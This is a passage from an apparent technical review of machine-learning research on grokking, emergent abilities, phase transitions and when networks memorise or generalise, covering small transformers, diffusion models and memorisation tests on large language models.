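A jump can also come from how the experimenter scores the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about model size. If each answer has ten symbols and a model gets each symbol right independently with probability *p*, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per symbol | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong symbols |
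|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per symbol rises by the same amount at each step, and the number of wrong symbols falls evenly. But the share of fully correct answers barely changes at first, then rises by 49 percentage points in the last step.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different symbols are not really independent, but the steepness depends on assuming that they are. If a model always got all ten symbols right or all ten wrong, the last step would only raise its accuracy on whole answers from 80% to 95%.

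They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models if only exact answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when the measure was the number of wrong symbols in the same outputs. Small test sets had added to the impression of a jump, because a model that is right once in 1,000 problems will usually score zero on a test of 100. With more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

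Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice, which both mark each answer 1 or 0. They could also create jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

The argument is convincing for long answers but does not explain grokking on modular addition. The answer there is a single symbol, so per-symbol accuracy is not raised to the tenth power. The held-out loss, which is a continuous score, also drops steeply.

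### Transitions that survive a change of score

Some jumps in language models' performance also persist under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language model checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss on the training text fell below a certain level. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, began to improve at a similar loss. This is good evidence that the threshold is not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. But the threshold marks where improvement starts, and the improvement after it can be gradual.

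*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still show jumps when the metric changes. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the full range of a model family's results by the size of a typical step. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together, a pattern that a single badly chosen score could not produce.

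Physicists have stricter tests for a phase transition. In theory, a true transition occurs only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is smooth, but it gets steeper in a predictable way as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these tests to modular addition, using the modulus as the size of the system. They measured how strongly a few components dominate the network's internal representation on held-out cases. If there is a transition, the curves of this measure for different moduli should cross at a shared point, and they found such crossings. The Akaike information criterion also favoured a transition over a smooth crossover by 16.8 points, a relative likelihood of about 4,400 to 1.

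Bi and colleagues could not determine the order of the transition, the property that matters most to the dispute. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, the system's state jumps. In a second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up, the state changes continuously, though very steeply near the critical point. So grokking could be a phase transition in the physicist's sense and still be continuous.

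### When an average hides the jumps

Most plots of performance against size show one network per size or the average of a few. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size on addition, with different random seeds. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly.

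When scores fall into clusters, both averages and single runs can mislead. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises with network size from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 13.5% to 81.5%, although every network scores either 5% or 90%. Someone who trains only one network at each size could easily see a jump of 85 percentage points, and the size at which it appears will depend on luck.

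Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern. The average score rose fairly smoothly, the most common score jumped, and the results for one seed across sizes could look like either. The clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because they remained when the measure was instead the largest loss on any symbol of each answer, averaged over the problems. Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in the loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after randomising its last layers and training it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

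As Zhao and colleagues added layers, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, and the chance of success rose gradually with further layers. There can therefore be a minimum size below which a network cannot learn a task, but the size at which people first notice the ability depends on chance.

Larger networks could also be more all-or-nothing than small ones. Zhao and colleagues reused Qin and colleagues' task of turning statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. In the data mixture where they varied network size, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on the sentences that distinguish the grammatical rule from the word-order heuristic. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

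These results are for finished networks, but the same caution applies to training curves. If each run groks abruptly at a different time, the average over runs will look gradual.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

A continuous measure can also miss a change altogether. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the table for addition modulo 31. Before starting these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network got all the training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

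The training loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer. The right answer still ranks first if every other answer has a lower probability. The loss can stay at that level while the network changes how it computes its answers.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the share of the variation in the inner layer's activity that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during training. At regular intervals, they also fitted a separate last layer to the current inner layer, using only the training pairs. This refitted version first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. The inner layer could therefore support accurate answers on held-out pairs thousands of updates before the network itself produced them.

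The flat training loss depends on an unusual training method. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan gave every update a fixed length, so the weights kept moving however small the gradient was. Deeper networks trained with a more ordinary gradient step still generalised, but their training loss kept falling as they did. Networks with one inner layer also failed a stricter version of the test in all ten runs at each of the moduli 47, 61 and 101. The result shows that a network can learn while its training loss is flat, but not how often this happens in normal training.

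### Measures that need no knowledge of the rule

We can't use restricted loss when the rule is unknown. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that need only the right answers. It divides a network into the earlier layers, which produce features, and the last layer, which turns those features into scores.

Their main measure is the critical dimension. The network represents each input as a long list of numbers. An experimenter compresses these lists at random to fewer and fewer numbers and checks whether flat boundaries can still separate the inputs by their answers. The critical dimension is the smallest length at which this works at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means that the network's representation separates the answers better.

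Chou and colleagues also fit a new last layer to the current features, much as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do, and compare its accuracy with the network's. A third measure, kernel alignment, indicates whether updates to the last layer help separate the answers equally well on training and held-out inputs.

They applied these measures to modular addition, to combining rearrangements of five objects, and to sparse parity with three relevant digits out of 40. In every case the critical dimension began to fall before held-out accuracy began to rise. On training inputs, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall came before that rise. Updates to the last layer were biased towards the training inputs, and this bias shrank as the networks generalised. The features therefore improved slowly from early on, which counts against a strict reading of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' account, in which features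 start to change only when the network leaves the lazy regime.

The evidence is weaker on held-out inputs, where roughly 5% to 50% of the fall came before the climb. At the lower end, nearly all of the fall came during the climb or after it. The figures are also averages over three seeds, which could smooth out sudden changes in individual runs.

The same measures suggest that some reported cases of grokking are misleading. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced delayed generalisation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by enlarging the starting weights and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the features got worse during the delay. The network ended at about 80% accuracy, where a much simpler method can reach nearly 98%. With normal starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that damage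 from the training set-up caused the delay, a cause that an accuracy curve alone would not have revealed.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

To settle whether the shift is sudden or gradual for a given task, an experimenter would need to follow continuous measures through many single runs, at several network sizes. Nanda and colleagues tracked the rule closely, but mainly in one small network. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of networks at many sizes but compared them after training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan come closest because they plotted every run for networks with one to five hidden layers, but they used unusual updates and were testing whether the loss stayed flat.

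The experimenter should choose the measures before training, to avoid picking a smooth one after seeing the results, and should report how long each run takes to go from, say, 10% to 90% of the total change in each measure. If this transition takes up a similar share of training in small and large networks, the shift is gradual, even if the accuracy curve looks steep. If the share shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, the network's internal computation also changes abruptly, and using a different score won't remove the jump.

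## Whether memorising or generalising comes first

Either memorising or generalising can come first. Power and colleagues' network fitted the half of the division table it was trained on hundreds of thousands of updates before it could fill in the other half. Singh and colleagues' networks first learned to copy labels from context, then lost that skill as they memorised. It therefore helps to measure both the time to memorise and the time to generalise in each run, and to ask what changes each of them.

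Which comes first depends on what counts as memorising. Work on grokking usually treats a network as having memorised its training set once training accuracy gets close to 100%. A network that used only the rule would also reach that accuracy, so this measures the time to fit the training set. Researchers who study image and text generators instead look for when a network starts to reproduce its training examples, which is more direct evidence that it has stored them.

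### A law for the delay in arithmetic

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how long networks with two inner layers took to memorise and to generalise on two standard grokking tasks, addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined the two tasks with three widths, four shares of the table used for training (from 30% to 97%), four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. The time to memorise was the first update with more than 99% training accuracy, and the time to generalise was the first with more than 95% held-out accuracy. The gap between them ranged from 100 updates to more than 100,000.

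Training broke down in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 generalised within the limit of 150,000 updates, and Kataria fitted a power law to those:

time to generalise ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay.

| Doubling | Divides the time to generalise by about |
|---|---|
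| The training data | 4.1 |
| The weight decay | 1.6 |
| The learning rate | 1.4 |
| The width | 1.2 |

To halve the time, an experimenter would need 41% more data or a network about 13 times as wide.

The law accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% with interactions between the settings included. Kataria tested the version with interactions by leaving out every run with one value of a setting and predicting those runs from the rest. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting. The exponent for data is fairly stable. It was −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stayed between −1.88 and −2.15 when Kataria varied the accuracy threshold between 85% and 99%.

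However, an increase from 30% to 97% of the table is less than two doublings, so a different curve might fit just as well. The fit also leaves out the 59 slowest runs, which had not generalised when training stopped, though the effects were in the same directions in a separate analysis that included them. The law covers only the time to generalise, not how the time to fit the training set depends on the data.

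The delay between memorising and generalising can disappear with enough training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained on only 20% of the addition table modulo 97, because its networks generalised without the delay when trained on larger shares.

Kataria also conjectures that the memorising solution is stable when weight decay is below about 1.0, so the network stays in it. The runs don't support this as a strict limit, because in one setting with a decay of 0.3, all five networks generalised after about 1,060 updates. Weak decay made failure to generalise more common, but some of the networks that failed may just have needed more than 150,000 updates.

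### Why weak weight decay means a long wait

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the delay exactly for linear models trained on squared error. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right value of w₂ is 0, and x₂ happens to be 0 in every training example. The training examples then say nothing about w₂. If it starts at 2, the model can fit the training set perfectly and still be wrong on any new input where x₂ is not 0. Only weight decay changes w₂, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each update. The number of updates it takes to shrink w₂ from its starting value a to a small value ε is therefore about

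ln(a/ε)/(ηλ).

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, shrinking w₂ from 2 to 0.02 takes about 4,600 updates. Halving the weight decay doubles that to 9,200. Starting from 20 instead of 2 adds only 2,300 to the original 4,600, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting value. Momentum, which carries a fraction β of each update over into the next, multiplies the time by 1 − β if the weight penalty is part of the loss. It makes no difference if the optimiser shrinks the weights directly.

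Shrinking w₂ improves the model only because the correct value of w₂ is 0. Kim explicitly requires the solution reached by training with weight decay to also be correct, in these directions, for new data. Gu and colleagues' theorem about smallest-norm solutions serves a similar purpose for large addition tables.

In a linear model where every quantity can be calculated, the formula closely matched the simulations, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about deep networks. Kim also trained networks on modular addition, where the delay grew in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, compared with 1 in the theory. Kim stresses that the theory's scope is narrow. It doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, the abruptness of the jump in accuracy, or the effect of the amount of data, which had the largest exponent in Kataria's law.

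The two results also disagree about learning rate and weight decay. Doubling either should halve the delay under Kim's formula, but Kataria found reductions by factors of only 1.4 and 1.6, respectively. Kataria timed the whole run rather than just the delay, and used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Kim's theory does not cover such optimisers, so the disagreement may come from these differences in method.

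### Diffusion models generalise before they copy

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a training image, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

A diffusion model reaches its lowest training loss by memorising the training images, not by learning the general solution. If no other images existed, the best estimate of the clean version of a noisy training photograph would be an average of the training images, weighted by how well each one matches the noisy photograph. When the noise is faint, this average is almost exactly the nearest training image. This estimate is the counterpart of Wurgaft and colleagues' memorising predictor. A network that matched it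 would generate only copies of training images, so a diffusion model can produce new images only as long as it has not fully minimised its loss.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, studied when the copying starts. One of their tasks used strings from an artificial grammar, with random symbols in place of noise. The grammar expands one hidden symbol into a pair of hidden symbols, then expands each of those into another pair, and the last step produces the visible string. Their main example had three levels, with 16 symbols at each level and four equally likely ways to expand each symbol. The strings therefore had eight visible symbols, and 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible strings were valid.

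Rules at the lowest level concern neighbouring pairs of symbols, and deeper rules concern longer stretches. Earlier work found that learning the rules up to level ℓ takes roughly v × m^(ℓ+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols and m the number of ways to expand each.

| Rules learned | Training strings needed |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 256 |
| Groups of four | 1,024 |
| The whole string | 4,096 |

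The number of updates needed for each level is proportional to the figure in the right-hand column and does not depend on the number of strings in the training set. But the time at which copying began was proportional to the size of the training set.

With 256 training strings, the network produced valid strings only once it had started to copy. With 16,384, its error rate fell below 15% well before any copying. Favero and colleagues also trained a network on 1,024 strings from a deeper, five-level grammar, which takes about 10,000 strings to learn. This network also began to generalise before it copied, learning the lower levels one after another, but it never learned the rules of the two deepest levels. Its strings satisfied those rules only when they were copies of training strings.

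Favero and colleagues checked that the networks were learning the grammar during the early phase, rather than their particular training strings, by training two networks on sets with no strings in common. The difference between the networks' outputs stayed small and steady until copying began, and then jumped. The researchers ran the same check on photographs of celebrities' faces, using two sets of 2,048 images with no images in common. Starting from the same noise, the two networks at first generated nearly identical faces. Once they began to memorise, their outputs drifted apart and each network's faces came to resemble its own training set. Attri and Guth's image classifiers showed a similar contrast between true and random labels.

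Two networks can agree without having learned a good solution. In the five-level grammar, the two networks agreed when neither had yet learned the deepest rules, and Favero and colleagues note that some of the early faces were inconsistent as a whole.

They explain the proportional delay by the weight of a single example in the loss. In a training set of P examples, each contributes 1/P of the average loss. The gradient towards a correction that helps with only one image therefore shrinks as the set grows, while the gradient towards a pattern that all the images share stays roughly the same. For kernel methods, they prove that the time to fit the details of individual examples grows at least in proportion to P. They observed the same proportionality in image models with about 500 million weights and in a diffusion model for text.

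Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of training images. The networks began to produce copies of training images after about 300 updates per image in the training set. The table applies these two figures to three training set sizes.

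| Training images | Time to generalise (updates) | Time to memorise (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,229,000 |

The order should reverse at about 330 images.

Larger training sets delay copying even when the network sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set in every update, so that after a given number of updates all the networks had seen each of their images equally often. Widening the network shortened the times to generalise and to memorise by the same factor, so width hardly affected which came first, except in the narrowest networks. They also conclude that copying never begins beyond a certain number of images, which depends on the network, because the network lacks the capacity to store so many.

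*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) compares diffusion models trained on different amounts of data and finds outputs that are neither copies nor entirely new images. These "spurious" samples do not closely match any training image, but the model generates them repeatedly, as if it had stored an image that was never in the data. They were most common in the transition between the two regimes, where copies became rarer and new images more frequent. Wider networks needed more data to make this transition. This is compatible with Bonnaire and colleagues' result, since extra width can raise the number of images a network can eventually store without changing which of the two times is shorter.

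### Language models on an artificial grammar

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* reports the same order in small transformers that predict the next word. In one experiment, the vocabulary had 60 words in six categories of ten, A to E and U. Every sentence had one word from each of A to E, in order, with a U word at the beginning or end. The experimenters trained the models on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and tested them on some of the others.

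In this task, we can calculate how well the grammar alone predicts a sentence. A network that assigns equal probability to all 60 words needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits per sentence. A network that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which combinations were in the training set, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.9 bits, where the extra bit is for the position of the U word. This is a reduction of 14.5 bits, and any further reduction on training sentences must come from memorising.

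Early in training, the loss on training sentences and the loss on held-out sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the smallest of the three networks, which had one layer, both stayed close to that level for a million updates. In the two larger networks, training loss later fell below that level while held-out loss rose, most of all in the largest network. The experimenters also measured how often each network gave a training sentence a higher probability than a held-out one. This figure started near 50% in every network, then climbed gradually to about 88% in the middle-sized one and rapidly approached 100% in the largest.

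Memorising could improve the networks' performance on the training set only slightly. Encoding a training sentence takes log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits with the exact list of training sentences, only one bit less than with the grammar. Memorising can also make the held-out sentences arbitrarily improbable. The small gain on the training set was still enough to move the larger networks away from a nearly perfect general solution.

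A second experiment examined how the networks represented words internally. Words from category M were always followed by words from N, and words from P by words from Q. The experimenters created artificial words by moving in small steps from the average representation of the M words to that of the P words. After only 300 updates, the largest network's predictions changed smoothly from N to Q along this path, which means that the categories occupied whole regions and not just the points where real words lay. By 76,000 updates this structure had weakened. Later it disappeared, and the network no longer predicted an N word even after the average M representation, though it still did after real M words.

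The study presents this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account, in which generalising starts only once capacity is full. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Morris and colleagues compared finished models, and a model that mostly memorises by the end of training could have generalised earlier. But their account doesn't describe the order in which a single model memorises and generalises during training, at least on data with a learnable grammar.

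### When more data slows learning

In Kataria's experiments, networks found the rule sooner when they had more data, and diffusion models with more data started copying later. But Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task where more data does not help a network find the rule quickly.

The task is to fill in the table that the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm uses to align two genetic sequences. A transformer receives two five-letter strings and has to output the table, which contains 36 numbers. The top-left cell is 0, and the values along the top and left edges decrease by 5 with each cell. Every other cell takes the highest of three values: the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't; the cell above minus 5; and the cell to the left minus 5. For example, if both strings begin with the same letter, the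 first inner cell is the highest of 5, −10 and −10. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

So and colleagues trained networks on between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach 98% held-out accuracy when trained on an intermediate number of examples. With more examples, they still generalised but needed more updates. On three-digit multiplication, used as a comparison, learning got faster with more data and then levelled off.

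To track memorisation separately, So and colleagues attached four random binary digits to each answer, which the network had to store because no rule predicts them. With little data, the network learned the tables and the random digits at about the same pace, while held-out accuracy stayed low. With more data, it fitted the tables first, although a table is far longer than four digits. As held-out accuracy began to rise, accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled the sum of held-out accuracy and accuracy on the random digits. This suggests that the network generalises and memorises at the same time, getting some training tables right through a partial rule and others by storing them. It also explains why, over part of the range of dataset sizes, adding examples made the training set quicker to fit.

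To find out why large datasets slowed learning, So and colleagues used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network had to predict eight successive rows from a row of 20 cells. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. In rule 150, it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 110 is less symmetrical. The next state is one bit of information, and the table shows how much of that bit can be learned from one or two of the three cells.

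| Rule | Bits from the best single cell | Bits from the best two cells | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 0.75 | Learning speeds up, then levels off |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | The delay shrinks, then learning slows down |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | Networks rarely generalise within the limit |

Under Rule 110, a single cell partly predicts the next state, so a network can do better than guessing before it has learned how the cells combine. Under Rule 90, a single cell has no predictive value if all rows are equally likely. But in a small sample, a cell's next state will match its left neighbour's current state slightly more or less than half of the time by chance. According to a proposal by So and colleagues, the network can start learning from these chance correlations, which average out in larger samples.

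They tested this by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones, where single cells do carry information under rule 90. With large datasets, the networks reached 98% accuracy on ordinary rows in far fewer updates. In another test, networks took longer, on average, to fit a set of 2,000 rows built to have no single-cell clues in the first step than to fit a random set with the same answers. Both changes also altered other properties of the rows, and nobody has measured such clues in the alignment task, so the explanation is plausible there but unconfirmed. By contrast, in Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, an easy partial solution slowed down the learning of the full one.

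The slowdown depends on whether we count updates or passes through the data. So and colleagues used 160 examples in each update, however large the dataset. Counted in passes, larger datasets needed less training. Kataria used the whole training set in every update, so each update was one pass. Doubling the data cut the number of updates to about a quarter but doubled the computation in each, so total computation fell by about half. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. The unit can't be the whole explanation, though, because multiplication with 160 examples per update showed no such slowdown unless the network also had to write out the intermediate steps.

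### What sets the order

How hard the rule is to find matters as much as the amount of data, because the same training set can be large for one rule and small for another. In Favero and colleagues' grammar, each extra level multiplies the number of training strings needed by a factor m, which is four in their main example. By their formula, three levels take about 4,096 strings and four levels take about 16,384. A network trained on 8,000 strings should therefore learn the complete grammar before it starts to copy if there are three levels, but not if there are four.

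Sparse parity is a more extreme case. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that Barak and colleagues derived a time to generalise that grows as n^O(k), where n is the number of digits and k is the number that matter. If the exponent were exactly k, going from two relevant digits to four in strings of thirty would multiply the time by 900. A table of stored strings doesn't grow when more digits matter, so for a fixed training set, a harder parity rule makes the network more likely to memorise first.

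The evidence on the effect of large starting weights is mixed. In Kim's formula, they lengthen the wait before generalisation only logarithmically and don't change the order of memorising and generalising. In Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's experiments, however, they delayed generalisation on images, where there is normally no delay. Large weights can also keep a network in the lazy regime, and Kim's theory does not describe how a network leaves it. Kataria found that the size of a network's weights when it had just fitted its training set did not predict when it would generalise, but this result came from only 14 runs, and the sweep did not vary the scale of the starting weights.

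Weight decay can speed up learning the rule, and it may also hold back later memorising, as a penalty on large weights did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The language models that lost their grammar were trained without weight decay, so it is unclear how much grammar they would have lost with it.

Regularisation matters most when storing examples would lower the training loss further. In modular addition with no wrong answers in the training data, a network that has learned the rule already gets every training pair right, so storing the pairs would barely lower its loss. For faces, or sentences sampled from a grammar, storing the exact training set always gives a slightly lower loss than learning the distribution it came from. On such data, a network with enough capacity and no regularisation will probably end up memorising if it trains for long enough, even if it found the general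 pattern first.

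## Whether the measurements hold for large language models

A large language model is trained to predict text in an enormous and varied collection, much of it from the web. Several features of this training make it doubtful that measurements from small synthetic tasks hold for these models.

Held-out accuracy is hard to measure because outsiders often can't tell which cases are missing from the training data. *Learned or Memorized?* notes that developers of models for code often don't disclose key information about their training data, and that this data may include many public tests.

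A language model also typically goes through its data about once, while small networks that grok usually see every example hundreds or thousands of times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that the loss on a passage can already be low before training reaches it, because the model has learned from similar text. A low loss on training text is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored that text.

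A language model also learns many tasks at once, at different speeds, so a change in one task may not show in the overall loss. Neither relative distance nor restricted loss applies directly to web text, because relative distance requires the ideal memoriser and the ideal generaliser, restricted loss requires the exact rule, and nobody can write any of these down.

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by giving language models synthetic tasks and by looking inside the models for signs of memorising that can be detected without knowing the rule.

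### Small changes to a logic puzzle

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example with two characters. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

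If Zoey is a knight, her statement is true, so Oliver is a knave. But then both halves of Oliver's statement are false, which makes the whole statement true, and a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. His statement is then true, as a knight's must be.

Suppose Zoey instead says that Oliver *is* a knight. The same reasoning shows that both are knaves. A model that stored the answer to the original puzzle would still label Oliver a knight.

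Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used changes of this kind to measure memorising. A program generates the puzzles, alters one statement or part of one, and works out the new answer. Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A score near zero shows reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

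Unreliable reasoning can raise the score too. A model that has stored nothing but has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle would score 0.25. Comparing training puzzles with new ones is therefore more informative than the score alone.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT4o-mini, which means they trained the finished models further on a narrower task. They used 1,000 puzzles for most puzzle sizes. GPT4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on the easier training sets. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters, so the models had memorised a good deal.

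The models had also learned to reason. Their accuracy on new puzzles rose during fine-tuning, and training on puzzles with one number of characters generally helped with other numbers. Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose even though, of the training puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share after they were changed. This can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 95% while the share falls from 80% to 45%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.43.

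The strongest evidence of reasoning comes from fine-tuning GPT4o-mini on a larger set of 10,000 eight-character puzzles, paired only with their answers. The model then solved 52% of new puzzles, up from almost none. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and there are roughly 10²⁴ such puzzles, so neither guessing nor stored answers can explain the result.

Two other experiments, which trained models on wrong answers, are harder to interpret. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the characters whose identities were still right. But they flipped a random number of identities in each answer, from one to all of them, so in a five-character puzzle only two were right on average. GPT4o-mini improved when no more than half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

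They also fitted a simple classifier to Llama3-8B's internal signals to separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the middle layers, but they measured this on the same 400 statements they used to fit it. With thousands of signals per statement, a classifier can separate even arbitrary groups. Accuracy was much lower before fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the model had learned something about truth in these puzzles.

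### Later models on puzzles and riddles

The low scores of 2024 are now mostly out of date. Without fine-tuning, most models that Xie and colleagues tested solved at most 70% of two-character puzzles and 11% of eight-character ones. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers and solved 86% of the eight-character puzzles. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with only 3 billion weights improved from 19.4% to 81% on new puzzles with three to seven characters after distillation, which is training on another model's output.

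The training method affects the balance between memorising and reasoning. *Logic-RL* (2025) used the same puzzles and memorisation score to compare two methods. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several solutions and then trains on a correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve puzzles, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Fine-tuning raised test accuracy only slightly, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy more, with little or no increase in the memorisation score.

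A model can do well on a family of puzzles and still rely too heavily on familiar patterns. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles. They may have relied on the usual meaning of "knight" rather than on memories of particular puzzles.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a similar weakness in later models, using riddles that depend on a trick and others that don't. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91.1% of the riddles with a trick and 43.5% of those without one. On the riddles without a trick, it looked for an inventive answer about 68% of the time. The older GPT-4.1 had nearly the same accuracy on both kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model tested that did not often look for tricks where there were none.

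### Small changes to programming tasks

*Learned or Memorized?* applies the idea of small changes to real tests, where outsiders don't know the training data. It covers eight openly available code models and 19 sets of programming tasks. For each task, the experimenters altered the prompt by increasing amounts, but never enough to change a person's answer, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next.

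Suppose a model's performance over five steps is 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, so the largest drop is 0.45. If performance instead declined evenly from 0.90 to 0.30, the largest drop would be 0.15. The assumption is that recall of stored text fails abruptly once the prompt no longer matches, while a more general skill declines gradually.

StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Scores were surprisingly low on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data. They were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair. On CVEFixes, a set of security flaws also suspected of being in the training data, every model scored below 0.1.

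The study takes the low scores as a sign that the models may be generalising, but the scores are weaker evidence that the tests are absent from the training data. A model could have stored many slightly different versions of a bug, so that small changes to the prompt would barely reduce its performance. A model that fails the original task can also score low, because its performance has little room to fall. The study acknowledges that a high score can mean either memorising or a gap in the model's knowledge. A synthetic task could separate these explanations, because the experimenter would know which versions the model had seen.

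### How far learning from one problem extends

Testing a model on a slightly changed training example shows only whether learning extends slightly beyond that example. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far it extends. They took 64 competitive-programming problems, for which a program is correct if it passes every test case, and matched each with four others at increasing distances from it.

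The nearest variant requires the same program in C++ instead of Python. The second has a new story but requires the same calculation, with the same inputs and outputs. The third is a different problem from the same family of algorithms, and the last is a programming problem with no deliberate connection to the original.

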